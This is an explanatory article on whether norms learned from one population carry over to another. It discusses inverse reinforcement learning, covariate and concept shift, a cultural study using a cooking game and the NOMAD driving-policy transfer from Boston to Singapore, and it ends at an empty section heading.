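# Using Norms Learned from One Population in Another Country, City or Community

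## What is a norm learned from one population, and why might it not hold elsewhere?

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about how one ought to behave in a given situation. For example, drivers stop for someone waiting at a crossing, and guests take off their shoes at the door in some places and keep them on in others. Machines that work among people have to meet such expectations. Nobody can write them all down, so engineers have machines learn them from records of what people do or from what people say is right and wrong. The people who supply this training material are called demonstrators, and they come from a particular place and community, the source population. The machine may then be used among other people, the target population, who may expect something else.

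*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes norms as the equilibria of groups that classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and sanction what is unacceptable. They argue that nearly every act falls under some norm, and that norms differ between groups and can change within a single interaction. Many norms are arbitrary. Dress codes and greeting rituals do nothing for anyone's material welfare, but groups enforce them, and enforcement can sustain almost any rule. A newcomer therefore cannot work out the local norms from general principles. Locals usually don't explain them either. They tend to sanction people with silence, avoidance or exclusion, so offenders have to guess what they did wrong.

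### Three ways to learn a norm from people

The most direct method is behaviour cloning. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that a person took. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driving policy of this kind. At each step, the policy takes in the car's speed and goal and the nearby vehicles and lanes, and it outputs a small change of position and heading.

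A cloned policy reproduces whatever the demonstrators regularly do, including habits that nobody expects of them. Wynn and colleagues tested how well language models can distinguish norms from such habits. They placed a newcomer model with two others that debated exam questions and answered the newcomer only if its messages obeyed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Newcomers given only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the newcomer was a frontier model. Adding components for inferring norms helped. But when the other two models also showed meaningless quirks, the newcomer copied those too, and the better it followed the rule, the more quirks it copied. Explicit penalties for needless copying did not stop this. The rules were artificial and concerned only the form of a text, so the experiment provides little evidence of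 how often the same mistake happens on a street or in a kitchen. It does show that a model can appear to follow norms by imitation without distinguishing them from meaningless habits.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour in them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a known difficulty with the inverse method, which is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action optimal. Researchers therefore add a criterion to choose among the candidates. One common choice, maximum entropy, assumes that people take a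 course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so one extra unit of reward makes a course about 2.7 times as likely. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applies the inverse method to a cooking game and recovers separate reward functions for Latino and White American players.

The third method fits a model to people's stated judgments instead of their behaviour. Its best-known product is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On held-out items from the same collection, it predicted the right judgment 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, the leading language model of the day. The demonstrators here are the crowd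 workers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that the workers behind part of the collection resemble American users of the task marketplace Mechanical Turk, who are younger and more educated than Americans at large, have lower incomes and include a smaller share of people of colour.

All three methods produce a norm model, a learned function that scores or chooses behaviour by how well it fits the demonstrators' norms. Cloning produces a policy that chooses behaviour directly, and the other two methods produce a score.

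### Joining the norm to the task

A machine usually has a job besides behaving well. The task reward measures how well it does that job, apart from norms, and the standard way to join the two is to add them:

total reward = task reward + *w* × norm score

The weight *w* sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one unit of norm score. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many systems treat ethics as one more reward next to profit or efficiency, while others only penalise bad conduct and give nothing for good. The norm term does seem to matter. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The agent with norm terms in its reward matched a language-model agent that followed the same norms, while the agent with only task reward did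 worse.

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, demonstrate the whole chain in a small grid world. An agent earns 0.1 for every time step it spends at a fire extinguisher and nothing for escorting six lost people out of danger. The experimenters inferred a norm reward from 50 demonstrations of rescue by a second program, not humans, and then used 25 comparisons between pairs of runs to set its weight. The resulting agent rescued everyone and spent the remaining time at the extinguisher. For comparison, they also set the weight by hand, using λ × task + (1 − λ) × norm. Dividing by λ leaves the best policy unchanged, so this is equivalent to task + *w* × norm with *w* = (1 − λ)/λ, and λ = ½ means a weight of 1.

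A cloned policy has no norm score to add to the task reward, but the reward can include a penalty for departing from that policy. Wang and colleagues train a driving policy for a new city on the task (reach the goal, do not collide, stay on the road) and subtract a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source-city policy, which measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. The penalty is greatest when the new policy drops actions that were likely under the source-city policy. The norm score here measures resemblance to the source city's drivers, so any local habits they have carry over too.

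It is hard to choose the right weight for a norm reward when adding it to a task reward. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, warn that the sum can lead to a compromise that neither respects the norm nor finishes the job. They preferred other ways of combining the two signals. In one of their tests, an agent acting as a post-office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses one form's reward each time it helps a customer. Two agents that used the norm score to scale the task reward up or down hardly helped anyone. A third, which used the norm score to re-rank its possible actions at every step, helped regularly and earned about 40 per cent of the best task score. The norm model was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about a rude boy and a polite one, and the researchers say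 it reflects Western society at the time of the comic.

### Four things that vary by place

Conventions are norms that are useful only because others follow them too. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but everyone on the road has to use the same side. A driving policy learned in Boston, where people drive on the right, works badly in Singapore, where they drive on the left. An agent can often find out the local convention from a map.

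Written law is the easiest kind of norm to look up, though applying it takes some work. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a red light, where one rule forbids drivers to proceed and another permits a right turn if it is safe. To combine these rules, a machine must also be told that turning right counts as proceeding, and it needs a definition of "safe", such as keeping at least a metre from any other object. Some jurisdictions don't permit the turn, so making it there is an offence.

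Informal practices are not written down, so someone has to observe them locally. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) gives the example of a robot that must wait in line with people. Whether it should stand patiently or press to the front depends on how that community queues. Traffic also has many informal practices, such as how small a gap a merging driver may take.

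People who recognise the same values still make different moral trade-offs between them. Two communities may both care about safety and speed, but one may give up more speed for a little safety than the other would. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues model this as a weighted sum, in which each agent applies its own weights to a common list of values.

The four overlap in practice. For example, whether a driver stops for a pedestrian depends on the traffic code, on what other drivers do, and on how much the driver values a few seconds.

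### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians have a vocabulary for the ways in which new data can differ from old. Let *x* stand for a situation and *y* for the right answer to it, here the action that the local norm calls for. The probability of meeting the two together splits into two factors:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

The first factor is how often each situation arises, and the second is the right answer once it has arisen. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define covariate shift as a change in the first factor alone, which brings new kinds of situations, and concept shift as a change in the second alone, which gives the same situations a different right answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a program that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and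 then has to do so in cartoons, where the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog". For concept shift, Kouw and Loog give the example of a medical prognosis whose categories change. Doctors begin to count as "complications" some outcomes that they did not count before, so the correct label changes even though the patients are no different.

The second factor is a probability because people in one place do not all agree. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows the answer for a given situation to vary in both the source and the target. This is realistic for norms, and it means a concept shift may be a matter of degree, with most people stopping in one town and a minority in another.

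Training can partly correct for covariate shift if each source example is weighted by how common its situation is in the target, divided by how common it is in the source. This requires records of situations from the target, but not the right answers for them. It fails when the two places have too little in common, because a handful of examples then carry nearly all the weight.

Concept shift has no such remedy. Kouw and Loog state that adaptation is impossible without labelled data from the target population, meaning records of both a situation and its local answer.

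### Two towns

In an invented example, an agent is driving a car toward a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Stopping reduces its task reward by 2, and driving on changes neither its task reward nor its norm score. A norm model trained in town A scores stopping at 3, while one trained in town B scores it at 1. If the norm score has a weight of 1, an agent using A's model gets 3 − 2 = +1 for stopping, so it stops. An agent using B's model gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it drives on. If the agent with A's model is used in town B, it will stop where a local agent would not.

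The A agent stops whenever the weight *w* exceeds ⅔, while the B agent stops only when *w* exceeds 2. They therefore behave differently only when *w* is between those values, although their norm models disagree at any weight. A designer could hide the conflict by raising *w* above 2, but that would also change how the car behaves in other situations.

Suppose the engineers in A collect ten or even a thousand times as many recordings. B's norm could be the same as A's, or it could differ as in the example. The recordings from A are equally probable in both cases, because B's drivers had no part in producing them. Any training method will therefore produce the same policy in both cases, and that policy will misjudge B's norm in at least one. More data from A makes the estimate of A's norm more precise but does not improve the estimate of B's. It also makes the model more confident, so checking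 the model's own uncertainty would not reveal the problem. Surveying B's streets would not reveal it either, because the crossings and pedestrians look the same as A's. Delphi's 92.8 per cent has the same limit. Its test items came from the same collection as its training items, so the figure measures agreement with those annotators and not with anyone else.

The agent could treat the town's name as part of the situation. Formally, that turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, because "pedestrian waiting in B" becomes a new situation with its own answer. But the recordings from A still contain no examples of that situation. Recordings from many towns would help more, since they would at least show how widely towns differ, though not which norm B follows.

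A norm learned in A can give wrong results elsewhere even if the norm itself is unchanged, because the recordings may not show how strong it is. Suppose the drawback of stopping is scored at 2 and every driver in A stops. Any score above 2 for the norm explains this, so 3 fits the recordings as well as 30. On a fast road where the drawback of stopping is scored at 5, a norm score of 3 means driving on and a norm score of 30 means stopping.

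A record of how people in B act at crossings, or of how they react when a car does or does not stop, would settle whether the learned norm holds there. Without one, an agent could decline to rely on the norm, but a car that hands over control at every crossing is much less useful.

The example doesn't show which town's norm is right. Drivers in B may be careless about pedestrians. Or pedestrians in B may normally wait for a gap in traffic, and a car that stops for them may be hit from behind. Recordings from B would show what people there do and perhaps what they expect, but someone would still have to decide whether the car should follow local practice. Peschl and colleagues likewise say that reward learning cannot by itself determine which values an agent ought to have, though they think that methods for learning conflicting values and trading them off could ease the problem.

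## Can an agent learn one group's norm by watching it?

A record of how local people behave can settle whether a learned norm holds among them, if a machine can extract the norm from the record. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with two groups of Americans in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recorded both groups playing the same cooking game, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, and checked whether the resulting agents differed as the groups did in helping a disadvantaged stranger at some sacrifice to themselves. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, mentioned above, is the 2023 preprint of the same study.

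The team compared Latino and White participants because earlier research describes Latinos in the US as more collectivist, and they expected the Latino participants to help more. The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, also cites its earlier finding that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more likely to act altruistically than other children.

### Two unequal kitchens

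The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens. Each chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for each one. The left chef can leave an onion for the right chef on a square between the kitchens, called the "cooperation bridge", but this takes time the left chef could have spent making soup.

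Each participant played three rounds with a partner, not knowing it was a bot. In rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easy kitchen, and the bot called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they swapped sides, and the bot left onions on the bridge for a randomly chosen half of the participants but never for the other half.

Of the 300 participants, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, defined as being born in Latin America or having ancestors from there. Oliveira and colleagues paid them for taking part and not for soups, so giving away an onion lowered their score but not their pay. The researchers say this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

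In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in that round (F = 11.81, p < 0.001). It was not significant in round 3, when everyone was back in the easy kitchen.

Participants whom the bot had helped in round 2 roughly doubled their sharing between rounds 1 and 3, while the others hardly changed. Because the team assigned the bots at random, the help must have caused the rise. Ethnicity can't be assigned at random, so the difference between the ethnic groups could come from any other difference between the two samples.

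### From recordings to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on round 1 only. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion reached the participant's own pot or the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge. They trained one agent on the Latino traces and one on the White traces. For comparison, they trained two more agents, one on only the sharing traces and one on only the cooking traces.

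These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages per soup. The other 2,482 onions went into pots, enough for at most 827 soups, so participants shared at least 0.58 onions per soup overall, far more than either group's average. Some participants may have shared many onions but delivered no soup, which would leave them out of the averages. Or the published averages may be per onion moved, since 476 out of 2,958 is 0.16. The groups differ either way, but the unit "per soup" is doubtful.

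The team described each moment of the game with 18 numbers. Six give the agent's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove, four give the direction it faces, and four mark its place on the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The last four are yes-or-no values for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the agent holds an onion and whether the other chef does. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a single reward.

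The training method, maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning, repeats the same few steps many times. It starts with an arbitrary reward function and trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. It then counts how often this policy visits each state of the game, compares the counts with those in the human traces, and adjusts the reward according to the difference:

change in reward for a state ∝ (visits by the humans) − (expected visits by the policy)

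If the Latino participants put an onion on the bridge more often than the current policy does, the method raises the reward for that state, and the next policy reaches it more often. The adjustments shrink as the policy's counts approach the participants' counts.

Both groups' reward functions gave a high value to onions in the agent's own pot, but they differed on states connected with helping. On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot count as 1, the other chef holding an onion had a value of 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one. The agent gets the same reward whether it gave the onion away or the other chef fetched it.

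### The sharing ratio

To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio. They rescaled the learned reward at each step to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the steps of a trace:

average reward of a trace = (sum of rescaled rewards) / (number of steps)

sharing ratio = (average reward of sharing) / (average reward of cooking)

For example, if sharing an onion averages 0.45 per step and cooking one averages 0.60, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio means that the reward function favours sharing more.

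The agent trained only on sharing traces had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the agent trained only on cooking. Even the cooking agent's ratio was above zero, because a chef carrying an onion to the bridge passes through some of the same states as a chef carrying one to the stove.

The ratio describes how a reward function values two courses of action, not how many onions an agent gives away. The University of Washington's announcement does report that the Latino agent gave away more onions. The published article includes an example run of each agent, in which the Latino agent shares an onion and the White agent cooks its onion instead.

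### New kitchens and a donation task

The team then tested the same reward functions in six new kitchen layouts, with no further training. In three, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it, as in the original kitchen. In two it took more steps, and in one it took about the same number. The Latino agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six, though both agents had fairly high ratios where sharing took fewer steps.

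The second test was about donating money rather than cooking. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At every step, each pays 1 unit in expenses, or sometimes 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other receives only 2. The first agent decides at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit.

Oliveira and colleagues carried over two values from the cooking game. They treated "onions in pot" as "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource". They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The reward at each step was therefore

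reward = 1 (if the agent has money) + *c* (if the other has money) − 1 (if the agent's balance falls to 0)

with *c* = 0.27 for the Latino agent and *c* = 0.08 for the White agent. The Latino agent donated more often over 100 episodes of 100 steps each. It still did so when the team doubled the length of an episode or changed how often the larger expense occurred.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that one donated unit keeps the other agent solvent for one step, which is worth *c* to the donor. Suppose also that the donor may later need that unit and spend one step with nothing, which lowers its total reward by 2 (a lost reward of 1 and a penalty of 1). Donating is then worthwhile if the chance of needing the unit is below *c*/2, which is 13.5 per cent for the Latino agent and 4 per cent for the White agent, so the Latino agent has reason to donate in more situations. The same reasoning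 explains why the agents tended to donate more when they had more money, since they were then less likely to need the donated unit.

The calculation also shows that the result follows almost directly from the two values of *c*. Once the designers had decided that money corresponds to onions, the agent with the larger *c* had to be at least as generous. The hard part of the transfer was matching the features of the new task to those of the old one, and people did that by hand. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that hand-made features can introduce bias.

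### Transfer to new tasks and transfer to new people

The experiment supports the claim that a reward function learned in one task can guide an agent in another, with help from the designers. The team trained an agent on each group and showed that the two agents differ, but did not test either agent among members of the other group, so the experiment provides no evidence about what would happen there.

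It isn't obvious what would happen if they did. The Latino agent would share more than White players usually do, which would leave it with fewer points and benefit its partner, so perhaps nobody would object. The White agent might seem selfish to Latino players, or they might not notice in a 60-second round. In Round 2, participants shared more after a bot had helped them, which partly answers the question, but the study did not examine what they thought of the bot.

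It is also unclear whether the agents matched their own groups in the new tasks. The participants played only in the original kitchen and never faced the donation task. The Latino agent donated more than the White agent, but Latino people may not donate more than White people in the same situation. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this and say that a mismatch would mean the agent is culturally misaligned. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A group's behaviour in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even when the games look equivalent to an outsider.

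Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggested in the university's announcement that a company could tune its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. That would require knowing how much local data is enough, which the team lists as an open question. The team has published its code and data, but no replication with new participants seems to have appeared.

### The group average and the individual player

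Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the published figures for round 1, the gap is 0.10 and the standard deviations are 0.28 for Latino and 0.21 for White participants, which gives a *d* of about 0.42.

If the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, *d* = 0.42 would mean that the curves overlap by about 83 per cent. A randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

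The scores can't be normally distributed, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions and a normal curve with the White group's average and spread would put a quarter of its members below zero. Most likely, many participants shared nothing and a few shared a lot. Many pairs would then tie at zero, so the chance that the Latino participant shares more would probably be lower than 62 per cent.

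Group membership also explains little of the variation in sharing between participants. The published F statistic implies about 4 per cent, if it comes from a simple comparison of the two groups. An agent that predicted each person's sharing from their group's average would make errors only about 2 per cent smaller than one that used the same average for everybody.

The training method also pools all the traces from a group, which discards most information about individuals. Ten people who each share a tenth of their onions look much the same as nine who share none and one who shares everything. The Latino agent's reward function may therefore not describe any particular Latino participant. It may be acceptable for a machine that serves a whole crowd at once and must behave one way toward everyone, but it is a weak basis for predicting what one customer wants. *CRISP* (2026), which trains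 reward models on culturally specific situations, cautions against using them to stereotype individuals or to infer behaviour from cultural identity alone.

### Telling a norm from a circumstance

Oliveira and colleagues measured only what participants did, so their data don't show whether participants thought people ought to share. They list as a limitation that they didn't ask participants what they believed or intended towards the other chef. A participant who shared an onion might have felt obliged to, expected most people to do so, or had a spare moment. One who didn't share might have rejected the norm or struggled with the controls.

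The samples also differed in gender. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White participants, and men shared more than women. The team reports a gender difference of about 10 per cent, twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Depending on how one reads those numbers, the extra men could account for between a quarter and a half of the gap in the raw averages. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the team controlled for gender, age and politics. However, the agents learned from the raw traces without these controls, so some of what the Latino agent learned may reflect the higher proportion of men in its sample.

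Even with perfectly matched samples, behaviour can leave its own causes open. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured this ambiguity in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, demands part of a sum of money and offers the rest to a second player. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers simulated proposers whose demands mix their own values with what they take to be the norm:

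demand = *v* × (demand by own values) + (1 − *v*) × (demand by the norm)

The weight *v* lies between 0 and 1. The demand based on the proposer's own values depends on how much the proposer prefers wealth to fairness. The demand based on the norm is halfway between the lowest demand the proposer has so far seen others reject and the highest it has seen them accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sum is 1,000, the norm is 700 and a proposer demands 600. The proposer's own values might call for 500, with the norm given equal weight, or they might call for 600, with the norm ignored. An observer can't tell which from one demand. But if later replies move the norm to 800, the observer can tell, because the first kind of proposer will demand 650 and the second will still demand 600.

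Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues used a program to search 19,392 combinations of the two hidden quantities for those that best fitted a proposer's demands. With four rounds or fewer, an average of about 69 combinations fitted equally well. With more rounds, the program found a single answer only about 60 per cent of the time. The conditions were very favourable, because the program knew the exact formula the proposers used and they never deviated from it. Real people are less consistent, and nobody knows the formula behind their demands.

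The ambiguity shrank when the program could interact with the proposers. After ten rounds of watching, it had a single answer in 57 per cent of cases. When it then took the second player's role and accepted or rejected demands to create new situations, the figure rose to 87 per cent, but this took about eight extra rounds on average. Asking the proposer instead what it would have demanded if an earlier reply had been different raised the figure from 57 to 84 per cent with fewer than two questions. The researchers note that a real person may find such questions hard to answer, because answering requires remembering exactly what had happened by that point.

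Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a related difficulty in a simulation of drivers choosing routes on a network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations among the values made it harder to learn how much weight a driver gives each one. If the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether speed or comfort matters more to them.

Inferring rules instead of rewards would make the result easier to check, but would not remove the ambiguity. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes work by Kasenberg and colleagues, who infer norms from behaviour and write them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what always or eventually happens. In the cooking game, such a rule might be "whenever the other chef calls for help, eventually leave an onion on the bridge". A participant could read that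 rule and say whether people ought to follow it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. But an agent could infer the same rule from recordings of people who share for some other reason.

The cooking game already includes one useful experiment, in which round 2 changed only how the bot treated participants. Sharing then rose in round 3 among those who had received help. This suggests that some of the sharing is a response to the partner rather than a fixed trait of the player or the group. Other changes would test the gap between the groups more directly. The team could lengthen the walk to the bridge or pay participants for each soup, and see whether Latino participants still share more. They could also ask participants what they think other people in their position would expect them to do.

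## Does a driving policy trained in one city work in another?

A driving policy trained on recordings from one city usually drives worse in another. Driving research comes closer to testing a move between populations than the cooking experiment did, because that experiment put its agents in new kitchens but not with new people. Lan Feng and colleagues found the drop in performance in 2024 with *UniTraj*, a framework for training and comparing models that predict where vehicles will go. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, even leading models trained on large datasets struggled in new cities. Companies therefore record human drivers in each city they enter and train further on the recordings, which is slow and expensive.

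Wang and colleagues asked whether a map could replace those recordings. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from drivers in a source city and continues training it in a simulator built from the target city's map, without any examples of local driving. Most other methods need text or recordings. LLaDA has a language model read the local traffic code, while RoCA, AdaptiveDriver and Wayve's models use driving data from the new city, at least when it differs a lot from the ones they were trained on.

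### The data and the two measures

The experiment uses nuPlan, a public collection of traffic recordings from US cities and Singapore. Wang and colleagues drew 4,000 nine-second scenes at random from each city and kept 800 of them for testing. Their main test moves a policy from Boston to Singapore, two cities that differ in road layout, traffic rules and the side of the road people drive on. The Singapore scenes all come from one district.

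In a test, the simulator sets up a recorded scene and the policy drives every moving vehicle in it. Each vehicle's goal is the place where the human driver ended up. Success is the share of vehicles that come within 2 metres of their goals in the nine seconds, regardless of how they get there. The simulator lets a car continue after a collision, so a car that scrapes another and still reaches its goal seems to count as a success.

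Realism measures how closely the policy's driving resembles that of the people in the recordings. The measure comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic. The policy drives the same scene many times, and software compares these runs with the human driver on nine features. Four describe motion, such as speed and acceleration. Three describe interaction: the distance to the nearest object, collisions, and the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. Two describe the road: the distance from its edge, and leaving it. For each feature,

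feature score = exp(average over time of ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of runs in which the feature falls in the same band as the human driver's at that moment. If 60 per cent of the runs match the human driver's speed band at every moment, the speed score is about 0.6. The overall score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

Recorded human driving gets a realism score of only 0.858 in Singapore and 0.831 in Boston, so scores from different cities aren't comparable. A policy that acts at random scores 0.407 in Singapore.

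### A simulator made from a map

NOMAD's scene generator takes the lanes and their legal directions from the target city's map. It places cars in the lanes, facing the legal direction, with starting speeds a little below the local limit. It gives each moving car a goal further along the lanes that the car may follow. The team generated eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of the Singapore map, or 25,600 in all.

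The generator also needs the density and speed of traffic. The map had no speed limits, so the team estimated them from the fastest car at the start of each recorded Singapore scene. They also fitted the traffic density to recordings. The policy was not trained on how anyone in Singapore steered or braked, but the simulator did use some statistics about Singapore traffic. Wang and colleagues say road signs and traffic sensors could supply the same information, and moderately wrong densities hardly changed the results.

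The generated scenes are poor imitations of real ones. Nearly all the cars in them are moving, whereas in a typical recorded scene half are standing still. The typical distance to the nearest car is 124 metres, against 27 in the recordings. A simple classifier told the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly. The policy improved anyway, so the right roads may matter more than realistic traffic.

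The reward has three terms:

reward = 1 (reaches the goal) − 0.75 (collides) − 0.75 (leaves the road)

NOMAD trains a driving policy by self-play, in simulation against copies of itself. Its reward has no term for traffic lights, giving way, smooth driving or the side of the road. The policy probably learns Singapore's convention of keeping left from the cars' starting positions and goals. Every car starts in a left-hand lane with a goal further along it, so a copy that drifts to the right meets oncoming copies and loses reward when it hits them.

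Reward alone could produce a policy that reaches its goals by driving in ways no human would. NOMAD limits this with the penalty described earlier, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the source-city policy:

D = Σ π⁰(*a* | *o*) × ln [ π⁰(*a* | *o*) / π(*a* | *o*) ]

Here π⁰ is the source-city policy, π is the policy in training, *o* is what the car observes, and the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. Training subtracts 0.08 times the average of D over a run.

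Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Boston policy steers right 80 per cent of the time in some situation and left 20 per cent. A new policy that reverses these proportions has D = 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼ = 0.83, which lowers the training objective by about 0.07 if it holds throughout a run. A policy that steers left 99 per cent of the time has D = 3.19, which lowers the objective by about 0.25. Training rescales the rewards, so they are not exactly comparable with these penalties, but avoiding collisions appears to be worth the departure from the Boston policy. When the team raised the weight on D above 0.08, the policy drove more like a person and reached fewer goals. Lowering the weight had the opposite effect.

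### Boston to Singapore and back

With no further training (zero-shot transfer), the policy cloned in Boston succeeded 42.25 per cent of the time in Singapore. A policy cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes succeeded 55.49 per cent of the time. NOMAD raised the Boston policy's success to between 87.28 and 94.27 per cent, and its realism from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770. The results are ranges because the team saved many versions of the policy during training and reported those that no other version beat on both success and realism. Among these versions, a gain of 7 percentage points in success came with a loss of only 0.012 in realism.

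Much of this gain has little to do with changing cities. The Boston policy succeeded only 55.77 per cent of the time in Boston itself. Moving it to Singapore reduced its success rate by about 13 points, while NOMAD added 45 to 52 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the cloned policies' poor driving, even in the cities where they were trained, to the small number of recordings, since cloning needs a great deal of data and small errors accumulate during a drive. Practice in the simulator corrected these general weaknesses as well as the mismatch between the cities.

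Three other training runs help separate the two effects. In the first, the cloned policy practised by self-play on recorded scenes in Boston and was then tested in Singapore without having seen its map. It beat the plain cloned policy, but its success levelled off well below NOMAD's and its realism hardly improved. Self-play therefore helps in general, but it helps much more on the target city's roads. A second policy, trained with both Singapore recordings and self-play, did only modestly better than NOMAD. The third learned by self-play on the Singapore map with no cloned policy to start from or stay close to. It reached its goals about 99 per cent of the time, but its realism stalled between 0.65 and 0.70, so the cloned policy had learned something about human driving from the Boston recordings that was still useful in Singapore.

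Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause:

| Percentage of attempts | Boston policy in Singapore | After NOMAD | Singapore policy in Boston | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| Collided | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Did both | 2.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

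The Boston policy fails in Singapore most often by leaving the road. Some lanes there are narrower than the ones it learned on, and in one example two cars drift off the road within 2.4 seconds. The Singapore policy collides about three times as often in Boston as the Boston policy does in Singapore.

One of these collisions results directly from following the wrong city's convention. Four cars controlled by the Singapore policy start on a curved road in Boston. One keeps left, which in Boston puts it in the oncoming lane, and it hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three of the four cars have collided, two have left the road and none has reached its goal. Similarly, in Singapore, two cars controlled by the Boston policy both drift right and collide after 3.3 seconds. With NOMAD's training, all the cars in both scenes arrive safely.

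The side of the road explains only a small part of the loss. To test this, the team flipped the Singapore map so that traffic ran on the right, then ran the Boston policy on it without further training. Success rose from 42.25 to 43.96 per cent. Flipping Boston's map raised the Singapore policy's success from 36.67 to 38.20 per cent. Realism fell slightly in both cases, so flipping a map may introduce other oddities. But NOMAD also brought a comparably large improvement between Boston and Pittsburgh, where everyone drives on the right. Most of the difficulty seems to come from differences in lane widths, junction layouts and the like.

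This is mostly covariate shift. A narrow lane is new to the policy, but the right response, staying in the lane, is the same in both cities. A change in which side of the road people drive on is concept shift, because the correct position on the same two-lane street is different. Kouw and Loog's rule that concept shift requires labelled data from the target still holds, because the map's legal direction for each lane serves as the label.

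One weakness of self-play is that copies of one policy can develop shared habits that nobody else has. Wang and colleagues trained five versions of NOMAD from different random starting points and mixed them in the same traffic. Each did as well with the others as with its own copies. This rules out habits peculiar to one training run, but not habits common to all five, which share a lot, including the cloned Boston policy they started from. When the researchers replayed the recorded movements of all the other vehicles, success fell somewhat. They suggest that the policy had come to rely on others to respond, for example by making room when it merged. Recorded cars can't respond, so this test is harsher than real traffic in one way and gives little evidence of how a Singapore driver would react.

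The realism score also improved because the cars stopped leaving the road, which has little to do with local customs. The score's road features rose from about 0.55 to 0.87 during training, while its interaction features stayed roughly level and its motion features fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. If NOMAD had learned Singaporean ways of following or merging, one would expect the interaction features to rise. However, a typical test scene contains only three vehicles, so there was not much interaction to imitate.

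### A policy that had never seen left-hand traffic

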